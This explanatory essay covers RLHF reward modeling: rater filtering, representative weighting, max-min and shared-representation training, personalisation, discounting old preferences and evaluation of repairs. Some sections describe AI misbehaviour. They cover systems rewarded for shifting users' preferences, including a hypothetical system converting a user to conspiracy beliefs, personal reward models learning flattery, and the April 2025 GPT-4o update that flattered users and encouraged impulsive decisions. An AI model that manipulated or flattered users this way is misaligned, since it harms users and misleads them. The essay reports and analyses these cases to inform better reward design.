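The less consistent half rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this difference as a bias introduced by unstable judgments. The difference could equally mean that more permissive people draw finer distinctions, in which case the filter removes their opinion and makes the model stricter. Checking the remaining raters' demographics would probably not reveal the loss, because personal traits barely predicted who counted as inconsistent. Li and colleagues, who built the dataset, treat disagreement in the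 ratings as information about people's values.

Filtering on true repeats is safer but still discards good raters by chance. If everyone has a flip rate of 14.7% and the developer drops anyone who flips on at least five of 20 repeats, about 16% of raters will be dropped even though all are equally reliable. Filtering by strength of preference excludes everyone's milder views. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only strong preferences for its main tests, which left 291 of 673 comparisons.

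A developer can limit the damage by removing raters only for getting obvious pairs wrong, then checking whether the remaining choices have shifted in one direction. As an alternative to removal, *NUTMEG* (2025) offers a statistical model that estimates each rater's reliability while allowing groups to differ consistently in their answers.

### Which preference should count

Even a test that perfectly detected real changes in preference would not determine which preference a model should follow. Suppose a student asks a chatbot in September for blunt criticism of their essays. In November, the night before a deadline, they choose the gentler of two answers, and they do so again the next day.

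People are usually the best judges of what they need now, which favors following the student's latest choice. A developer who overrides it is substituting its own judgment. But the student made the earlier choice calmly, and perhaps because they expected to weaken later, which favors following that one instead. A third view is that the model should follow whichever preference the student would endorse on reflection. This fits the idea that a chatbot should serve people's considered interests, but someone has to decide what counts as reflection, and a developer could use this standard to justify ignoring what users say.

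Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow changes in preference that come from experience or thought, and ignore those that come from fatigue or distraction. But the two kinds can look the same in the data. In their study, the more consistent participants relied increasingly on the feature they cared about most. They may have been settling on a clearer view, or tired of weighing eight features. The researchers conclude that developers cannot tell which from choices alone, and also need people's reasons.

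Ghafouri and colleagues argue that on many subjects people form a view only when someone asks, so there may be no existing preference to follow. They accept that if a person picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference for A. They would not train on the choice this way if it depended on the wording of the question or if the person had no view at all.

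The rule of following the latest choice has another weakness when the model can influence that choice. Wu cites experiments in which researchers swapped people's answers without telling them. Those who didn't notice later shifted their preferences, and even their voting intentions, toward the swapped answers. If a chatbot's influence is similar, always following the latest preference would reward it for making users easier to please.

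A pooled reward model can sometimes avoid choosing between people's earlier and later preferences. If as many people switch from blunt to gentle answers as the other way, the overall split stays the same and so does the score. A model that adapts to each user has to choose. The latest preference seems a reasonable default once the person has given the same answer to a reworded question, unless they had asked the model in advance to hold them to an earlier one. When the stakes are high, the model can show the user both choices and ask which they stand by. They may make up that answer on the spot too, but they will know that they are choosing between two of their own preferences.

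## Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

The right repair depends on which test the reward model failed. If the raters differ from the target population, the developer can change whose choices count. If one score serves some groups badly even with the right raters, the developer needs another way of combining the raters' choices. If preferences have changed, the developer needs to collect newer choices or give old ones less weight. The wrong repair wastes money and can hide the fault. For instance, a more varied pool of raters will not help people who are also outvoted in the target population.

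### Changing whose choices count

When the rater pool leaves out a group, the developer has to recruit people from that group, preferably many people who each make a few comparisons. Recruitment is slow, and the new raters may still not be typical of their group.

If every group is present but in the wrong proportions, the developer can reweight the existing choices. Suppose a group makes up 10% of 1,000 raters but 30% of the target population. Multiplying the weight of its 100 members by 3 and that of the other 900 by 7/9 corrects the balance, but it reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 692 raters. This loss grows as the weights become more unequal.

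In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrowed a method from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers pick members by lot within quotas. They took the 1,394 PRISM raters with usable comparisons and set quotas for seven characteristics, including religion, education and age, to match US adults. An algorithm then built a lottery over all the panels of 145 people that met the quotas, making the smallest chance of selection for any rater as large as possible. The "Hard Panel" method draws one panel and trains only on its choices. The "Soft Panel" method keeps all the raters and weights each by their chance of selection. Both methods give raters equal weight before any adjustment, however many comparisons each one made.

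The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with DPO on each version of the data. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they fit 75 principles, which a separate group of about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on. The Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all the data 61.8% of the time, and the Soft Panel model did so 52.0% of the time.

The Soft Panel's smaller advantage, 2 points, probably shows more accurately how much better representation helped. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel loss equals the average Hard Panel loss over every panel the lottery could draw, so better representation alone should have helped both methods about equally. The Hard Panel's extra gain may come from the particular 145 people drawn, since the researchers trained on only one panel, or from repetition. The panel supplied 5,737 comparisons against 57,750 in the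 full data, and every model trained for the same number of steps, so the Hard Panel model trained on each comparison about 20 times instead of twice. Shortening its training to correct for this did not change the ranking of the models, but a developer should still draw several panels before attributing the gain to the quotas. The Soft Panel's advantage could also come partly from weighting raters equally, which the full-data model did not do.

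The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members took part from the US, so a British graduate could fill an American graduate's place. No members of the public judged the answers. A later version of the study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, added a second dataset and calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". The Soft Panel was more competitive where drawing a single panel would have discarded much higher-quality data.

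Both methods require a record of each rater's characteristics, which few datasets include and which raises privacy concerns. Neither method can represent a view that nobody in the rater pool holds.

### Training for the worst-off group

To address the aggregation problem, Chakraborty and colleagues carry out max-min training in five steps:

1. Start with one reward model for each group expected in the data.
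2. Assign each rater to whichever reward model gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices together.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of its assigned raters, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Score the policy's current answers with every reward model and find the group with the lowest average.
5. Update the policy to raise that group's score, keeping the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, then return to step 4.

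The method needs several comparisons from each rater and a record of which rater made each one, but no demographic data. Without that record, distributional preference learning can still flag divisive answers, but it cannot sort the raters into groups.

In the experiments with Tulu2-7B, the grouping steps placed every simulated user in the correct group by the fourth round. This was an easy test because the two groups had nearly opposite instructions. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained policy's answers to the original model's. All the policies were trained with equal numbers of users in the two groups.

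| Preferences of the two groups | Single reward model: first group | Single reward model: second group | Max-min: first group | Max-min: second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School level; PhD level | 56.0% | 52.0% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Concise; informative | 53.7% | 54.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| Friendly; unfriendly | 55.9% | 52.6% | 57.8% | 55.6% |

All six rates are higher with max-min training, by 2.9 points on average. But each rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so this is weak evidence of a real improvement. The PhD group's rate is 15 points higher with max-min training than with the single reward model fitted to a ten-to-one mixture. But the mixture of raters also differs between those two, so the gain can't be attributed to max-min training alone.

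The main technical objection is to step 4, which compares scores between groups. The Bradley–Terry model determines each group's scores only up to an added constant, as Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) point out in *SharedRep-RLHF*. Suppose the policy's answers average 1.0 on one group's reward model and 1.5 on another's, so the first group looks worse off. Adding 1 to all of the first group's scores would fit its choices equally well but make the second group look worse off. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by restricting the form of the reward. A developer can also avoid it by comparing how much each group's average has risen since the start of training, because the constant cancels.

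However, measuring gains does not make the groups' scales comparable. A group that splits 98–2 between two answers has a score gap of 3.9, while a group that splits 60–40 has a gap of 0.4. The second group can therefore appear to gain little even from a policy that always gives its favourite answer. A cluster of careless raters, whose choices are close to random, would also appear to gain little, and max-min training could end up optimising mostly for them. The developer should therefore retest the members of any cluster whose reward model scores all answers nearly the same before using that cluster to train the policy.

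Max-min training also faces a moral objection. Under it, a small gain for the worst-off group justifies any loss to everyone else, as long as they remain better off than that group. Some people will accept this for medical advice but not for the length of a recipe.

### When the minority has too little data

A separate reward model for each group learns only from that group's choices. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with different shares of minority data and found that max-min training needed about 20% minority data before the minority did roughly as well as the majority.

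Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns what the groups have in common from all the data. The score that group $u$ gives an answer is

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^{\top} B\, w_u$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that describes the prompt and answer, $B$ is a table that combines them into a few shared traits, such as brevity or cheerfulness, and $w_u$ contains the group's weights on those traits. With 768 numbers and two traits, $B$ has 1,536 entries, which everyone's choices help to estimate. The group's two weights must add up to one, so only one number has to be estimated from the group's own choices.

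The researchers compared the methods on film reviews and school maths problems. The simulated minority mostly wanted reviews to be cheerful and maths solutions to proceed through guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: max-min | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: max-min | Maths: SharedRep |
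|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep did better than max-min training wherever the minority supplied 10% of the data or less. On maths, max-min training did better once the minority's share reached 15%, so 20% is not a general threshold. Max-min training also scored higher on maths with 1% minority data than with 5% or 10%, which a shortage of data cannot explain. Results probably varied more between training runs than the paper's small error margins suggest.

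The number of minority comparisons should matter more than their share. The error bound that Mukherjee and colleagues use for max-min training depends on how much data the group supplied, and a group with only 5% of a million comparisons still supplies 50,000. Sharing also helps only if the groups have something in common. In these experiments, both groups were designed to give some weight to concise reviews and correct solutions. If only one group cares about a trait, $B$ may not represent it.

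### Giving each user a different score

Even a fair compromise leaves people with answers they would not have chosen. A personalised reward model avoids the compromise by taking the user into account as well as the prompt and answer. Gârbacea describes how developers can learn a short numerical profile of each user, train a small set of extra parameters for each one, or split the reward into a shared part and a user-specific part. The data can come from a user's ratings, edits and stated preferences.

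Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that minority users gain while others lose nothing, and cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on the LaMP benchmark. The argument is strong for preferences about length, tone or technical depth. A low-income student can read about the Pell Grant while a richer one reads about something else, and neither has to compromise.

The main worry with a personal reward model is flattery. If a user tends to choose answers that agree with them, the model will score agreement highly. This is less of a problem with a pooled reward model, where the preferences of people with opposite opinions partly cancel out. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation can create filter bubbles, lock in a user's existing values and make manipulation easier, and proposes letting answers vary only within safety limits that apply to everyone. But ordinary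 safety rules don't prohibit flattery, such as telling someone that their business plan is brilliant. A stricter design would let the personal part of the reward affect only permitted traits, such as length and vocabulary, and leave accuracy to the shared part.

To test for flattery, developers can write two user histories that differ only in an opinion the user has expressed, then score two fixed answers to a factual question, one correct and one that agrees with the user's mistake. The correct answer should score higher with both histories.

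### Giving old choices less weight

If people now choose differently between the same saved answers, collecting new choices is the most direct repair. The developer can start with the kinds of prompt where opinion changed and keep the old comparisons elsewhere. Meta's chatbot team gained about 12 points of accuracy on its newest data by adding the latest batch, although that gain may have come from changes in the answers rather than in people's preferences. New batches cost money, and any old comparisons left in the training data still pull the scores toward the old preference. If people's standards have risen but their choices are the same, the comparisons need no repair, and re-anchoring can correct the absolute ratings.

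A discounted loss reduces the pull of old comparisons without deleting them. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, developed a version of DPO called NS-DPO, for "non-stationary". Applied to an ordinary reward model, the same idea gives the loss

$$L(\phi) = -\sum_i \gamma^{a_i} \ln \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i^{+}) - r_\phi(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

where $a_i$ is the age of comparison $i$ and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. With a monthly discount of 0.8, a comparison from the newest month has a weight of 1, one from the month before has 0.8, and one from a year earlier has 0.07. The only extra information needed is the date of each comparison.

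Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama-2-7B with simulated drift. In one dataset, the simulated preferences shifted gradually from Americans' survey answers to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In other datasets, one reward model labelled the earlier comparisons and another labelled the later ones. When most labels changed and the switch came late, NS-DPO's advantage in accuracy reached 20%. NS-DPO did as well as DPO when there was no drift.

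These experiments show that discounting works when preferences reverse, but real preferences may change far less. In one set of experiments, the researchers also set $\gamma$ with a formula that used the date of the switch, which a developer would not know. The exact value may not matter much, since any discount from 0.5 to 0.9 led to similar final accuracy when they tested a small artificial problem. Adding the date to the prompt barely helped, perhaps because the model then had to predict preferences for a date it had never seen.

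A developer can choose $\gamma$ by training a reward model with each of several values on everything except the newest batch, then keeping the value whose model best predicts the choices in that batch. If $\gamma = 1$ does best, the old choices are still useful. A lower value may do best only because recent comparisons contain answers more like the current policy's, so this result does not prove that preferences drifted.

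### Adapting from a few recent choices

Another approach adapts the reward model when it is used, instead of changing the training data. The developer gives the model a few of a person's recent comparisons, and it infers that person's preferences without retraining. This could help with both unfamiliar groups and changing preferences.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, that does this. They prove that if it sees only people's choices, it can keep mispredicting some new people no matter how many examples it receives. Adding the time each choice took removes the problem, because a quick choice suggests a strong preference. The proof covers a network with one simple layer that decodes everyone's choices by the same linear rule. Choices alone can be enough with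 a different method, since under the same assumptions, fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to enough varied choices by one person would recover that person's scores.

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, describe a method that doesn't need rater identities in the original data. It finds the main directions in which the crowd's choices vary, then uses a new user's answers to a few questions to decide how much weight to give each direction. They contrast it with an earlier personalised method that needs rater identities and a fixed number of questions, and that can end up not using the information about the user. They tested their method on simulated driving and robot-control tasks, so its value for chatbots is unknown.

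Adapting from so few choices also makes the reward model sensitive to noise. If a user picks short answers 70% of the time, there is a 16% chance that they will pick the long answer in at least three of five comparisons. A reward model that relied on those five comparisons would then get their preference backwards.

The user may also never make a choice that reveals the change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can infer a new preference from events in a user's life. One simulated user liked Socratic discussion until she became a chief executive, after which she wanted direct frameworks. She mentioned the new job but did not say that her preference had changed. Each of the 4,245 questions came after about six months of conversation with a simulated user and offered five possible replies. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies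 usually matched the old preference.

All 25 models in the main test chose the outdated reply in more than 25% of their wrong answers, the share expected if mistakes were spread evenly across the four wrong options. The average was 29.2%, so the effect is modest, and models also did badly when nothing had changed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly. The researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, which makes low scores more likely.

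On a smaller test of 200 questions about changed preferences, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5% and 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. When those conversations also included a sentence in which the user stated the change, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. Tools that search the history for relevant passages lowered accuracy in the models tested, because a conversation about a new job looks unrelated to a question about discussion style. The simplest remedy may be for the chatbot to ask whether an old preference still holds after the user mentions a major change.

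To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Each participant rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events that went ahead, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This is evidence that everyday preferences can change quickly, but the estimate does not subtract the noise that appears when people repeat a rating.

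### How one repair can undo another

Discounting old data removes information about small groups first. Suppose a minority has supplied 1,000 comparisons, spread evenly over 40 months, which is 25 a month. With a monthly discount of 0.8, the weights $w$ of these comparisons add up to 125 and their squares to 69.4. The effective number of comparisons is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{125^2}{69.4} \approx 225$$

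The standard error of anything estimated from the minority's choices therefore roughly doubles. A minority that had just enough data for its own reward model may no longer have enough, even though its share of the total is still 10%. A majority with 9,000 comparisons is left with the equivalent of about 2,025, which may still be enough.

A milder discount of 0.95 would leave the minority with an effective number of about 750 comparisons. If preferences are changing too fast for that, the developer has to collect more minority comparisons. At a discount of 0.8, collecting $m$ comparisons a month eventually gives an effective number of about $9m$, so maintaining an effective number of 1,000 takes about 111 minority comparisons a month instead of 25. The developer could also combine discounting with the SharedRep idea, keeping old data at full weight for learning the shared traits and discounting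 it only for learning each group's weights. This assumes the traits have stayed the same, and none of these studies tested the combination.

A small panel causes a similar conflict. A panel of 145 people contains about three members of a group that makes up 2% of the population. That is the correct proportion for a pooled reward model but far too few people for a separate model of that group. A developer who wants both should recruit extra members of small groups, use all of them to fit each group's reward model, and reduce their weight when calculating a population average.

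Personalisation makes later preference data harder to interpret. Once users receive different answers, they are no longer comparing the same things, so a difference between two groups' choices may come from what each group saw. If everyone also judges the same set of saved answers, whatever version of the product they use, the groups can still be compared.

### When a system is rewarded for changing people

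Collecting feedback continually may help developers keep up with changing preferences, but training on that feedback can also reward a system for causing the changes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a user called Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows them anyway, Bob becomes a believer and wants more. The first exposure scores −100, because he judges it by his original preferences. Each later one scores +100, because he judges it by his new ones. Showing him conspiracy theories ten times therefore scores $-100 + 9 \times 100 = 800$. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system trained to maximise the sum of these scores will learn to convert him.

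Relying only on Bob's original preferences has the opposite fault. If he already believes in the conspiracies when the developer collects the data, the system will keep reinforcing his belief, even if he would otherwise have outgrown it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals for a system whose users' preferences can change. Each goal either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best action. Rewarding only short-term results removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

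Much RLHF scores one answer at a time, so the policy has less opportunity to accept a bad rating now in exchange for better ones later. But repeated retraining can still shift users' preferences without any planning. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model a cycle in which users pick their favourite outputs, the developer trains the next model on those picks, and users gradually come to like whatever the model usually produces.

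An example shows the first half of the cycle. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are gentle and half are blunt, and users choose the gentle one 55% of the time when offered one of each. If the next model learns only from the chosen answers, 52.5% of its answers will be gentle. After 20 rounds the share is about 89%, although nobody's preference has changed. If users also grow used to gentle answers, they choose them more often and the share rises faster. Wei and colleagues prove that when training uses only the users' picks, a type of output with a large enough early lead takes over completely, and that which type takes over can depend on the starting point.

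Mixing in a fixed set of reference data can prevent this. If half of each round's training data comes from a reference set split evenly between the two styles, and users keep choosing gentle answers 55% of the time, the share of gentle answers settles at about 52.5%. Wei and colleagues show that with enough reference data, the model and its users reach the same outcome from any starting point. The bounds in their proof require reference data to make up more than five sixths of the total, though less may be enough in practice. Their experiments used small image and text models with simulated feedback loops, so the speed of any such process in real chatbots is unknown.

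Reference data also has a drawback: it preserves its authors' preferences, including outdated ones, so using it to prevent unwanted influence also slows the response to genuine changes of mind.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Fresh feedback can make a model worse, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to the model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

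According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also reported that users' saved memories made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so generally. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

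A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time, and people often like being agreed with. The ratings were recent and came from the product's actual users, so they would have looked like an improvement in timeliness and sampling. Collecting more of them would have given a more precise measure of what users liked in the moment without revealing the problem.

The usual checks did not catch it either. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision. Its release requirements did not include a test for flattery. Afterwards it said it would add one, let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests looked good,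 and give more weight to hands-on testing.

The episode shows that people can reward an answer when they first see it, even though the developer, and perhaps the same people later, would reject it. It is not evidence that GPT-4o changed what its users wanted, as the system in the Bob example does. OpenAI also published no figures that separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes.

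### Running the failed test again

After a repair, the developer should repeat the test that the reward model failed, with raters and prompts that were not used in the repair. The developer should also train a comparison model with the same amount of data and computing but without the repair. Any retraining changes a reward model somewhat, and the comparison model shows how much of the improvement would have come from retraining alone.

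| Fault found in the first test | Evidence that the repair worked | Possible harm to check for |
|---|---|---|
| A representative sample reversed some rankings | The new rankings match the choices of another representative sample | Lower accuracy for groups whose weight fell |
| The model predicted one group's choices badly | Accuracy rises on new members' choices, and they prefer the new policy's answers | Other groups prefer the old policy |
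| People's choices between saved answers had changed | The new rankings match the latest choices | Lower accuracy for small groups with few recent comparisons |

The developer should set a limit for the harm check in advance, such as a loss of no more than 3 points of accuracy for any group. A small test would miss most losses, so failing to find a significant loss doesn't show that a group is unharmed. If the old and new reward models rank 20% of a group's test pairs differently, and the group has lost no accuracy, the developer needs about 1,400 independent choices from that group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 3 points. A group too small to supply that many needs a looser limit, and the developer should report the remaining uncertainty.

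A repair that relies on user feedback also needs a check for whether the new policy changes users' preferences. The developer can randomly assign users to the old or new policy for a few months, then ask both groups to judge the same saved answers. If the groups now choose differently, the policy has changed what people prefer. Asking users whether they welcome the change won't establish whether it was legitimate, because those who changed most may be the most likely to approve. But the developer will know not to count their approval as independent evidence that the new policy is better.

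When two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, no single score can pass the test for both. The developer can look for a third answer that both groups accept, ask the user which kind of answer they want, or give different users different answers. If none of these is possible, the developer has to choose which group to favour and should publish the test results for both groups.
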